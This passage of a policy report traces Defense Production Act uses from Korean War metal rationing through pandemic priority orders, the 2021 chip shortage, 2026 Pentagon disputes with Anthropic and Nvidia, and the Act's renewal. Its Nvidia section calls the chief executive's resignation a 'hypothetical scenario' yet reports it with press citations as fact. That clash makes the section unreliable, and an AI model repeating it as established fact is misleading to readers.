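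Allocation could raise a harder question if Commerce ordered a company to reserve nearly all of a data center for government work. The company would still own and operate the building, but it could argue that the order was in effect a seizure. A court would have to decide how far Congress meant the power to allocate "facilities" to go. *Youngstown* offers little help, because the government did not claim that any law authorized Truman's seizure.

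The ruling also leaves some room for emergency action without a law. Justices Tom Clark and Harold Burton both voted against Truman, but Clark wrote that when Congress has not laid down a procedure, the president's power depends on how grave the situation is, and Burton said the case did not settle what a president could do about an imminent invasion or attack. The three dissenters would have upheld the seizure. Bell says the ruling denied presidents any constitutional authority to seize private property for national defense, which is broader than what the Court decided.

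### The strike and the end of controls

After the ruling, the government returned the mills and the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days. Officials tightened the Controlled Materials Plan, but it could only divide the steel that was left. By mid-July, stocks were dangerously low for military and civilian manufacturers. Truman helped the two sides reach a deal on July 24. It raised wages and benefits by 21.5 cents an hour and the price of steel by $5.20 a ton.

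The president's economic advisers estimated that the strike reduced national output by about 20 million tons of steel and 520,000 cars, or 12 percent of a year's car production. Workers lost $600 million to $700 million in wages. The losses increased doubts about the whole mobilization program. In June 1952, Congress renewed the allocation power for only one year and cut the budgets of many of the agencies that ran the controls.

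Dwight Eisenhower campaigned against the controls in 1952 and quickly dismantled them after taking office in 1953. The decision was easy because factories were meeting the military's current needs and armistice talks were under way. The administration closed most of Wilson's nineteen agencies.

The government kept a smaller allocation program. In 1984, Reed and colleagues reported that it still covered steel, copper and aluminum, along with nickel alloys. They warned that a wartime program based on actual material shortages would probably look very different.

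### Why these metals were easy to ration

The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) covered only listed forms and shapes of carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminum. Officials could therefore control metal as it left the mill, without tracking the thousands of products made from it. They could measure the metal by weight and use bills of materials to estimate how much each tank or aircraft required. Steel of a given grade and shape was also much the same whichever mill made it, so officials could redirect it from one manufacturer to another.

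The United States had large steel and aluminum industries, so officials could control much of the supply under American law, but they had less control over copper. Dorn finds that the United States failed to get a strong international system for sharing scarce metals, which made its own shortages worse.

Finally, the metals that weapons makers needed most were also the ones in short supply throughout the economy. Reed and colleagues call this a coincidence, but it meant that by controlling three metals, officials could influence what almost every factory in the country made.

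## The pandemic: ventilators, vaccines and the chip shortage

Between 2020 and 2022, the government used Title I for ventilators, masks, vaccine supplies and the ingredients of infant formula. Priority orders got many of these goods to the government quickly, which sometimes hurt other customers. Most of the extra production came from government money and from plans that companies had already made. A severe chip shortage also stopped car factories in those years, but the government did not use priority orders to relieve it.

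### How the health agencies started

The Department of Health and Human Services bought most of the medical supplies, but few people there knew how to use Title I. Health officials told GAO that three of 20 contracting officers had experience with it. In a 2019 exercise that simulated a fast-spreading virus, participants were unsure how the Act applied to medical shortages. When the pandemic began, the department had not acted on the exercise's recommendations about the Act.

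In early 2020, officials set up a new approval process for using the Act, with the White House Coronavirus Task Force as the final step. In urgent cases, the task force had one hour to object. By September 30, 2020, the health department and FEMA had placed priority ratings on 25 contracts for medical supplies, worth about $3.3 billion.

| Item | Rated contracts | Units ordered | Value (millions) |
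|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilators | 9 | 180,906 | $2,340.4 |
| N95 and similar respirators | 12 | 888.6 million | $623.5 |
| Air-purifying respirator kits | 2 | 28,950 | $136.5 |
| Goggles | 1 | Over 200,000 | $3.4 |
| Syringes | 3 | Not disclosed | $154.6 |

The contracts in the table add up to 27 because one of them covered three kinds of item.

Contracting officers recorded the rating in the federal procurement database for only four of the 25 contracts. GAO said this would make it hard for agencies and Congress to judge whether the ratings worked.

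### General Motors and the ventilators

On March 27, 2020, Trump told the health secretary to use the Act to make General Motors accept and prioritize a contract for ventilators. The government had been negotiating a contract with GM, and Trump complained that the company was wasting time. GM was already preparing to build ventilators. A week before the order, it had announced a partnership with Ventec Life Systems, a small ventilator maker, and on the day of the order the two companies said they would use a GM parts plant in Kokomo, Indiana.

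In April, the health department announced the $489.4 million contract for 30,000 ventilators, or about $16,300 each. GM and Ventec finished the work around the end of August, roughly on schedule.

The order probably added little to this. The trade publication Supply Chain Dive later wrote that it was unclear how much the order had helped. GM and Ventec already had a plan and a factory but lacked a firm commitment from a buyer, which an ordinary contract could have provided. The order may have ended the negotiations sooner. The rating also let the companies get parts ahead of other customers, which was probably its most useful effect. On April 2, Trump signed a similar order to help six other ventilator makers get the materials they needed.

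Ford and General Electric had a similar partnership. Together, the two partnerships were to supply nearly 80,000 ventilators, or about 44 percent of those on rated contracts. GAO notes that the carmakers had spare capacity, so they could make ventilators without building fewer cars. A factory already making accelerators around the clock would have no spare capacity.

By the end of September, the government had received most of the ventilators on its rated contracts. It needed fewer than it had expected, and the health department had reduced two of the orders.

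### 3M, masks and exports

Also on April 2, Trump authorized FEMA to use the Act to get N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that hospital workers wear, from 3M. The company had been increasing production since January and was making nearly 100 million respirators a month worldwide, about 35 million of them in the United States. It said it was already giving priority to FEMA's orders.

The administration also asked 3M to import more respirators from its foreign factories and to stop exporting American-made ones to Canada and Latin America. 3M agreed to the first request but publicly objected to the second. It said hospitals in those countries depended on its respirators, and that other governments might retaliate by blocking exports to the United States, leaving Americans with fewer respirators overall.

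On April 6 the two sides agreed that 3M would import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mostly from China, and could keep exporting to Canada and Latin America. A FEMA official told GAO that 166.5 million of the respirators FEMA had ordered had arrived by September 10.

The imports brought the United States a larger share of what 3M was already making. They also depended on China's permission, because US priority ratings do not bind companies abroad.

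On April 10, FEMA used the allocation power to restrict exports more generally, barring companies from exporting certain respirators, surgical masks and gloves without its approval. It soon exempted several kinds of shipment, including those to Canada and Mexico. The restrictions lasted until June 2021.

The health department also used the Act's ban on hoarding by designating respirators, ventilators, gowns and other supplies as scarce. In one case, federal prosecutors charged a person with hoarding and seized more than 100,000 face masks and 500,000 pairs of disposable gloves.

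None of this ended the shortages. In early September 2020, FEMA still had unfilled requests from states and other governments for:

- 2.7 million medical N95 respirators
- 15.8 million surgical masks
- 149.3 million nitrile gloves
- 8.8 million gowns

FEMA did not expect the supply of N95 respirators to meet demand until January 2021.

To get more respirators made, the government had to pay for new production. By September 2020 it had committed $278.7 million, through Title III and similar programs, to five projects that would eventually make 822 million more N95 respirators a year. By September 2021, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), production capacity had risen by more than 50 million respirators a month. The increase came well after the worst shortages.

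### Vaccine supplies

Many vaccine makers were competing for the same suppliers of scarce items such as filters, pumps and glass vials. Operation Warp Speed, a joint program of the health and defense departments to speed up vaccines and treatments, put ratings on its contracts so that manufacturers could get these supplies first. Baker counts 18 uses of the Act in the second half of 2020 to direct raw materials to vaccines and treatments.

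In an article published by DVIDS, the US military's media service, Navy Captain Brian Durant, who led the program's manufacturing work, compared the ratings to "head-of-the-line" privileges. The program's senior counsel, Gregory Gillette, said officials considered the effects on others before approving a rating. Several vaccine makers also had contracts with foreign governments, so officials had to make sure the companies used the ratings only for American orders.

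The ratings seem to have worked well for the companies that had them. Company representatives generally told GAO that the Act gave them timely access to materials and helped them expand production faster than they could have alone. GAO heard from only a few companies, all of which had benefited from the program, and did not choose them to represent the whole industry. Their account is still plausible, because a new vaccine plant can sit idle for lack of one type of filter, and moving a few filters from another customer can let it make many more doses.

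The Biden administration used ratings in a similar way in 2021, when it helped the drug company Merck get supplies to make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Merck already had the factories, and the government was also paying to convert them.

Foreign vaccine manufacturers had to wait for supplies. In April 2021, Adar Poonawalla, the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker by number of doses, publicly asked Biden to lift what he called an embargo on raw materials. American officials replied that there was no export ban. But when a supplier had nothing left after filling rated orders, the effect on a foreign customer was much the same. That June, the administration removed the ratings from supplies for three vaccines that US regulators had not authorized, which let suppliers decide which of those orders to fill first.

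### The drug that lost its place in line

Tepezza was the only drug approved in the US for thyroid eye disease, a rare condition that causes bulging eyes and double vision and can lead to blindness. Its owner, Horizon Therapeutics, relied on a contractor, Catalent, to make the finished drug at a plant in Indiana.

In December 2020, Operation Warp Speed ordered Catalent to prioritize production of a Covid vaccine, which S&P Global identified as Moderna's. Catalent then canceled production slots for the drug Tepezza that Horizon Therapeutics (2020) described as "previously guaranteed and contracted." On December 17, Horizon announced that it would run short of Tepezza by the end of the month, and from that day it started no new patients on the drug.

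Horizon began supplying Tepezza again in April 2021, a little over three months after it expected to run short. CIDRAP, an infectious disease research center at the University of Minnesota, reported in *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption* that about 2,000 patients may have gone without the drug for more than four months. One of them had received six of her eight doses. By the end of March her vision was blurring again, and she had stopped driving on freeways.

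Horizon Therapeutics sold $343.7 million of its drug Tepezza in the last quarter of 2020. For the first quarter of 2021, it reported $2.1 million in Tepezza sales, all from an accounting adjustment for the previous year (Horizon Therapeutics, 2021).

This is only a rough estimate of what the order cost Horizon. Demand for the drug was growing, so without the order the company might have sold more than $343.7 million of it in early 2021. But some patients probably delayed treatment rather than giving it up, and Horizon sold $453.3 million in the second quarter. Sales in 2021 were about double those of 2020.

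The shortage also delayed research. Horizon Therapeutics' *Horizon 2021 Annual Report* says the company postponed two clinical trials and a safety study that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had required. The safety study did not begin until the last quarter of 2021.

Horizon restored supply by making more of the drug in each production slot, after the FDA allowed larger batches in March 2021. Horizon had no other manufacturer when Catalent canceled, and the FDA didn't approve a second one until December.

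Horizon's contract did not protect its place in line, and if it had sued Catalent for damages, Catalent could have relied on the Act's liability shield. An AI company would be in a similar position if a rated order took data center time the company had reserved. It might be able to move some work to another cloud provider, unless every provider was full.

### Infant formula

In February 2022 Abbott recalled some of its infant formula and closed a large plant in Michigan after several babies became ill. Stores across the country ran short. On May 18, Biden found that formula ingredients met the section 101(b) test of being scarce and essential, and he gave the health secretary the power to prioritize and allocate them. The health department's first priority orders, a few days later, helped Abbott and another manufacturer, Reckitt, get ingredients and filters.

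The orders could not make up for the closure of Abbott's plant, which was the main cause of the shortage. The government also flew in formula from abroad, and supplies recovered gradually as these imports arrived and Abbott resumed production. For AI, the orders matter less than the finding that the ingredients of baby formula were essential to the national defense. If a president can make that finding, it would be much easier to make the same one for AI accelerators.

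### The chip shortage of 2021 and 2022

The chip shortage began in 2020, when people at home bought more electronics and the pandemic closed some factories. Carmakers canceled chip orders when their sales collapsed that spring. By the time car sales recovered, chipmakers had sold much of their capacity to electronics companies.

GAO's *Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2022) describes the damage. An auto industry representative said the shortage had led North American factories to make 3 million fewer cars in 2021. New car prices rose 11.8 percent and used car prices rose 37.3 percent. The White House estimated that the shortage might have cut US economic output by a percentage point that year. Other industries suffered too. One medical device maker waited more than a year for chips in 2021, up from 56 to 84 days in 2019.

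Carmakers lobbied the Biden administration for help, and some of their supporters wanted it to use the Act to give carmakers priority for chips. Chipmakers and large electronics companies opposed government intervention. In May 2021 a coalition that included Apple, Google and Microsoft told congressional leaders that the government should let the industry correct the shortage itself. These companies had an interest in keeping the chips they had ordered, but administration officials also worried that helping carmakers would hurt other industries.

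### Commerce's demand for information

The administration did use the Act as a threat. Officials did not know where chips were going or whether some companies were hoarding them, and chipmakers and their customers blamed each other. In September 2021, Commerce asked companies throughout the supply chain about their production, inventories and orders. Answering was voluntary, but Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo warned that if companies refused, she had other ways to get the information, referring to the Act's subpoena power.

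More than 150 companies and other organizations, including nearly every major chipmaker, responded by the November deadline or soon after, though some left out confidential customer details. Commerce did not carry out the threat.

The answers showed that chip buyers typically held 40 days' supply of the hardest-to-get chips in 2019 but less than five by 2021, so a short interruption at one chip factory could stop a car plant. Commerce also found that chip factories were running at more than 90 percent of capacity, which left little room for a priority order to increase production.

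### Why priority orders were not the main response

Moving chips between industries would have been difficult even if the administration had wanted to try. Many chips work only in the product they were designed for, so a car factory could not use chips that a phone company had ordered. The government would have had to redirect factory capacity instead and wait for the factory to make a different chip. GAO reports that the whole process can take up to 100 days.

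Much of that capacity was also abroad, where Commerce's ratings did not apply. An industry association estimated that the United States had only 12 percent of the world's manufacturing capacity for some types of production.

Finally, ordinary cars did not belong to any approved defense program. Biden could perhaps have argued that the car industry was important enough to economic security to count as critical infrastructure, but he would then have had to explain why carmakers deserved chips more than medical device makers.

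Even the defense industry, which already had priority, ran short of chips. Contractors supplying weapons to Ukraine in 2022 said chips were their biggest problem, according to GAO. Each Javelin anti-tank missile needs more than 200 chips. The priority ratings did not prevent delays, though they may have shortened them.

The Biden administration mainly brought companies together to share information and asked Congress to fund chip factories. In August 2022, Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided about $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry. New chip factories take years to build, so this money was meant to make future shortages less likely.

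### What GAO's experts advised

In 2022, GAO interviewed 17 experts from industry, government, universities and nonprofits about how to reduce the risk of chip shortages. Several (GAO's term for six to nine) opposed having the government prioritize and allocate chips according to industries' needs. One said the government could not react fast enough, and another said chips were too specialized.

Two experts thought Title I could help the defense sector in an emergency, but not in the long run. One expert warned that defense priority comes "at the expense of some other customer" who is also short of chips, such as a maker of cars, critical infrastructure equipment or lifesaving medical devices.

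The same expert said that long-term priority also makes it harder for chipmakers to judge true demand and decide how much to invest. For example, a customer that fears losing its place in line might order twice as many chips as it needs. The chipmaker could then build too much capacity, or distrust the orders and build too little.

The interviews do not show how many of the experts supported using the Act, because GAO let them choose which of more than 70 policies to discuss, and many said nothing about priority orders. Some also worked in the industry that the government would have regulated. But their warning fits what happened to Tepezza, and it applies even more to accelerators. The 2021 shortage was mainly of older, cheaper chips, whereas the shortages of 2026 involve accelerators and the memory they need. A chipmaker that misjudges demand for these could waste billions of dollars on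 a factory.

Several of the experts suggested stockpiling chips or chipmaking supplies for national security, which would let the government meet an emergency without displacing another customer's order. Others doubted this would work because chips are so specialized, and a Pentagon official added that stored parts can deteriorate. A stockpile of accelerators would also quickly become less useful as newer models came out.

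## Two threats in 2026: Anthropic and Nvidia

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make the AI developer Anthropic supply its model, Claude, without restrictions on military use. The Pentagon already had Claude but wanted different contract terms. In November, the Washington Post reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Act to pressure Nvidia's board, which the Pentagon denies. The Pentagon reportedly wanted the board to bring back the company's chief executive. The government issued no order in either case, and neither dispute was about a shortage, unlike the pandemic cases.

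### The restrictions Anthropic would not drop

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into more of the department's work. It also gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. This history comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided one of two lawsuits Anthropic later filed.

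Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can kill without a human deciding to fire.

In fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, given what a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

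The restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not technically enforce them on military systems or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. The Pentagon was therefore mainly asking for permission, although Claude might still have refused some requests because of its training. Under the Act, it matters a great deal whether the government wants permission or a different model.

### Hegseth's ultimatum

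Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. The Pentagon might instead use the Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

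The two threats are hard to justify together, since one treated Claude as too dangerous for military use and the other treated it as something the military needed. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, and Hegseth chose the designation. He never issued an order under the Act, so the courts have not decided whether one would have been legal.

### What the Act would have allowed

Anthropic would have had trouble arguing that the Act does not cover AI at all. In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Act to make AI companies report on their training of powerful models, their safety test results and their model weights. But the order relied only on Title VII, which lets the government gather information, while Hegseth was apparently threatening to use Title I, which can compel a company to supply something. Some Republicans called even Biden's order overreach, and Trump later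 rescinded it.

The day after the ultimatum, Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the legal answer depended on exactly what the government demanded. This table separates four possible demands. Its examples for Nvidia are hypothetical.

| Demand | Example for Anthropic | Example for Nvidia | Government's legal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move up the queue | Answer the Pentagon's requests to Claude first | Ship the Pentagon's accelerators first | Strong |
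| Accept a contract | Sell Claude to the Pentagon on the usual terms | Accept a Pentagon order for accelerators it already sells | Fairly strong |
| Change the terms of sale | Supply Claude without the two restrictions | Supply accelerators without the usual software license terms | Disputed |
| Make a new product | Retrain Claude to remove its safeguards | Design an accelerator for a missile | Weak |

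The government ordinarily uses the priority power to have its orders filled before those of other customers. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers this use well established and says agencies already apply it to software and computing services. It would not have helped Hegseth, because the Pentagon's complaint was not about slow service.

Rozenshtein describes the power to force a company to accept a contract as largely untested, but its routine form is familiar. The DPAS rules require suppliers to accept rated orders for things they normally sell, and they don't list disapproval of the customer as a ground for refusing. If Anthropic had decided to stop selling to the military, the government could probably have used a rated order to keep buying Claude on the usual terms. Anthropic was not trying to stop, though Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch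 suppliers if it wanted to.

### Changing the terms of sale

Hegseth most likely wanted the same model under a different contract. The government could have argued that it was not asking for a new product, because Claude's weights and abilities would stay the same. Anthropic could have replied that its restrictions were part of the service it sold, and that it did not offer anyone Claude without them.

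Under the DPAS rules, Anthropic might have been able to refuse an order whether the two restrictions counted as terms of sale or as part of the product. It could have argued that they were regular terms of sale, which a buyer normally has to meet, because they had been in its military policy from the beginning. If a court instead treated them as part of the product, Anthropic could have said that it did not supply Claude without them.

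The Commerce Department can override both grounds for refusal, so Hegseth would have needed its help. A court might then have had to decide whether the Act lets Commerce replace a company's terms with the government's.

The government's best argument comes from the allocation power, which the president may use "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defense calls for. Read literally, this wording could let him allocate Claude to the Pentagon on the condition that Anthropic's restrictions do not apply. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording arguably favors the government, but he agrees with Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk."

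Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, is more suspicious of the wording. He calls it the kind of language that executive branch lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching."

A court could also read "conditions" more narrowly, as rules for dividing a limited supply (such as metal during the Korean War) rather than a power to rewrite the seller's contract.

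Commerce's regulation supports the narrower reading. It treats allocation as a fallback for when priority orders are not enough, and Hegseth did not claim that Claude was scarce. The administration could have tried to change the regulation, but it was unlikely to manage that in the three days it gave Anthropic.

### Demanding a new model

Retraining Claude to remove its safeguards would be a much larger demand. Baker reports that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security think the government can require companies to accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make. He disagrees because the Act does not say so, and he thinks such a power "ought to be clearly stated in the law."

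The Act's definitions would give the government some support. They count developing a critical technology item as a "service," and the government could describe retraining Claude as such development. But the definition does not settle whether a president can make a company perform a service it has never offered.

The major questions doctrine would make the government's case harder. Under this doctrine, courts expect Congress to speak clearly before they read a law as giving the executive branch vast power. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently used it when it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

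The government could respond that Congress wrote the Act so that presidents could direct private industry. This is a good defense of an order for priority access to Claude, but a weaker defense of an order to build a different version of Claude. The government might also say that a dispute with one supplier is too small to count as a major question. But if the government won, a future president could use the same argument to make almost any company develop almost anything.

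The closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their work. In one case, a New York judge refused to issue the order, saying the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer." The Pentagon would have a stronger legal case, because Congress did give the president power to compel production when it passed the Defense Production Act. But a judge might be just as reluctant to make a company build something it considers harmful.

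Forced retraining would also raise a First Amendment question. If a company's choices about how to train a model are expression, then making Anthropic remove Claude's safeguards could force it to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some decisions about what an algorithm shows people are protected expression, but several justices questioned how far this principle extends. The courts have not settled whether the principle covers training a model. Anthropic would have found this argument harder to use against a change in its contract terms, because the model would have stayed the same.

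### The supply-chain-risk designation

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, but that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

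The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws that let it exclude risky suppliers. One defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system or otherwise subvert it, for example by adding unwanted functions. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, only one earlier use of these laws had been publicly reported.

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts, one for each law, and got opposite results.

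In California, Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* describes the ruling as a permanent bar on enforcing the measures. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied the company a fair process, and had misused the supply chain law.

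Lin reasoned that Hegseth's threat to use the Act was inconsistent with treating Anthropic as a likely saboteur, because such an order would have meant the company was essential to national security. She also pointed to what officials did afterwards. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using.

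In April, however, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case. The judges thought the financial risk to one company mattered less than the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department.)

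On September 25, the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

The courts disagree partly about what Anthropic could do to Claude and when. Lin found that the company could not alter or shut down a model once it was running on military systems. Katsas was concerned with what Anthropic might build into a model's design. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, but tests may not reveal everything training has put into the model.

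The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in the Washington case, argues that a supplier cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations." This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a weaker reason to stop military contractors from using Claude in their unrelated commercial work.

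The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would let the government punish companies for refusing Pentagon demands. As of November 20, the court had not announced whether it would. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

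If the ruling stands, officials will have a penalty that is easier to use than the Act. The Pentagon can exclude a supplier without that supplier's cooperation, whereas it would need Anthropic's engineers to retrain Claude if it ordered that under the Act. But excluding a supplier leaves the Pentagon without the product it wanted.

### The effort to bring back Nvidia's chief executive

In this hypothetical scenario, the chief executive of a leading AI chip company resigns on November 12, 2026, and admits to an affair. Press reports raise the possibility of a link to a foreign intelligence service, which that country's government denies. The board at first insists that it is not considering his return, but reinstates him on November 23, saying it is confident that this carries no national security risk.

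Three days later, the Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Hegseth, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg and others had discussed using the threat of the Act as leverage over Nvidia's board. A Pentagon official said the discussions "never happened" and that none of Hegseth, Feinberg or Michael had made such a proposal (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*).

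The Act would not have let officials put Huang back in charge of Nvidia. The priority power excludes employment contracts, and nothing in Title I covers who runs a company. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* also notes that the law does not let a president make personnel changes at a private company.

An unnamed administration official told the Washington Post that the Act could instead "force Nvidia to shift more of its production to military projects," which would be less profitable. This is partly right, because the Pentagon could place rated orders for accelerators, which could delay Nvidia's commercial orders.

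The Pentagon would pay the usual price for accelerators that Nvidia already makes, so Nvidia might lose little beyond the goodwill of customers whose orders were delayed. Nvidia would lose more if its engineers had to spend time on specialized military products that sell in small numbers, but it could normally refuse an order for a product it doesn't already make.

An order large enough to worry Nvidia's board would also require a large budget and an approved defense program that could use the chips.

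The government's motive could also matter. If the Pentagon needed the accelerators, a rated order would probably be lawful even if officials also hoped to influence the board. If it did not need them, Nvidia could argue that the contract was not necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense, as section 101(a) requires. The president has wide discretion to decide whether a contract meets that standard, so Nvidia would need good evidence of the real purpose. Anthropic had such evidence in its case because Trump and Hegseth had posted their complaints about the company on social media.

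### Whether an unused threat can be enough

Rozenshtein argued in February that Hegseth did not have to win in court, because a credible threat might be enough to change Anthropic's behavior. Baker had made the more general point that having a power available can provide "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation."

The threat against Anthropic failed. The company had publicly committed itself to the two restrictions, and it had a reasonable chance of defeating an order in court. Refusing an order would have been risky, since violating the Act can be a crime. But Bullock suggested that Anthropic could comply under protest and ask a judge to block the order temporarily, which can happen within days. So the company could reject the ultimatum without deciding whether it would disobey a formal order.

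The February threat might still have influenced other AI companies, but it does not explain agreements they had already made. Rozenshtein wrote that other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before then, and that Elon Musk's xAI had done so for classified work. Trade groups later told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, but they meant the designation and the ban on doing business with Anthropic, which the government had actually imposed.

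Officials got the result they wanted at Nvidia, but there is little evidence that the Act caused it. The published accounts describe Pentagon leaders discussing a threat, not delivering one to the board. Trump said he had contacted the directors and "convinced them" to bring Huang back. The Jerusalem Post cites a New York Times report that Vice President JD Vance helped obtain assurances for the directors that the administration did not consider Huang a security threat. The board had to satisfy itself on that point, so these assurances are a more likely explanation for its decision.

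A better example of a successful threat is Commerce's 2021 request for information about the chip shortage, which nearly every major chipmaker answered after Raimondo hinted at the Act's subpoena power. The government clearly had the power to demand information, and answering was a fairly small burden for the companies. Hegseth had a much weaker legal basis and was asking Anthropic to give up something it considered essential. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a threat is more likely to work when the government has clear legal authority and the company has little to lose by agreeing.

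Members of Congress from both parties objected to the government's role in Huang's return. Republican Senator John Curtis asked which officials had advised Nvidia's board and what they had told it. Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren said the administration must explain what "input" it had given. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts said the reinstatement did not excuse Nvidia from answering for national security concerns and "unaccounted-for chips."

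None of the senators mentioned the Act in the remarks that Cook quotes. Lawmakers were already considering bills to narrow it, but limits on formal orders may do little about threats made in private. A rated order is a document that the company can challenge in court and Congress can ask to see. If an official only mentions the possibility of an order to a company's directors, Congress may never learn of it unless someone talks to a reporter.

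## Congress and the renewal of the Act

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress let it lapse for six weeks in 2025 and has since renewed it three times, never for more than eight months. As of December 9, 2026, it was due to expire on December 11. A House committee has unanimously approved a bill that would renew the Act for five years and change many of its powers, but the bill has not become law.

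### From six-year renewals to stopgaps

Section 717 sets the expiry date for Title I, Title III and most of Title VII. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), a few provisions never expire, including the liability shield, the rules on voluntary agreements and the government's power to block risky foreign investments.

Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950, sometimes for years at a time. The last long renewal expired on September 30, 2025, as a government shutdown began. Congress revived the Act with *Public Law 119-37* (2025), the funding law that ended the shutdown.

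| Law | Enacted | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Defense authorization act for 2019 | August 2018 | September 30, 2025 |
| *Public Law 119-37* | November 12, 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| Defense authorization act for 2026 | December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Public Law 119-103 | September 2, 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

The latest extension of the Act is one sentence in a stopgap funding law, which the House approved 370–48. It appears between provisions on a food aid program and a fee for regulating chemicals in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026).

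On December 9, the House voted 344–74 to fund most of the government through March 19, 2027. Senate leaders wanted a larger package that included a farm bill, a surveillance law and more money for munitions, according to *The House passes a short-term government funding bill* (Freking, 2026). The Senate postponed its first procedural vote, according to *House passes stopgap spending bill to avert government shutdown* (Heckman, 2026).

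To keep the Act in force, a law has to change the date in section 717; funding the government is not enough. The Act does not appear in the division titles of the new stopgap (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026) or of the annual defense bill, whose negotiated text the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on December 8. But a one-sentence extension would not need its own division, so the titles are weak evidence that Congress means to let the Act lapse.

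### What a lapse does to rated orders

In the earlier example, an Ohio factory received an Army order for power supplies on March 1. Suppose the Act had lapsed on March 10.

The Army's order should keep its priority if the Act lapses. Under section 717(c), a lapse does not affect the carrying out of contracts the government has already made under the Act. The factory would still have to make the Army's power supplies before the cloud company's.

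The Air Force's order arrived on March 15, after the supposed lapse. The Air Force could still have bought power supplies, but the Act would not have required the factory to accept the order or fill it before other customers' orders.

The DPAS rules treat a change to an existing order as a new rated order if it significantly alters the supplier's schedule. If the Army raised its order from 200 units to 300 during the lapse, it probably could not claim priority for the extra 100. It could change the shipping address or reduce the quantity without creating a new rated order.

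It is less clear whether the factory could still place rated orders with its suppliers. If it had not yet ordered its controller chips, it could argue that a rated order for them was part of carrying out the Army's contract. The Texas chipmaker could reply that this was a new order under a power that no longer existed.

If the Defense Production Act lapses, the military can still use older laws. The Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president place mandatory orders for military supplies. In January 1991, when the Defense Production Act had lapsed and the Gulf War was about to begin, President George H. W. Bush told agencies to use the 1948 law and two related ones to get priority for military goods.

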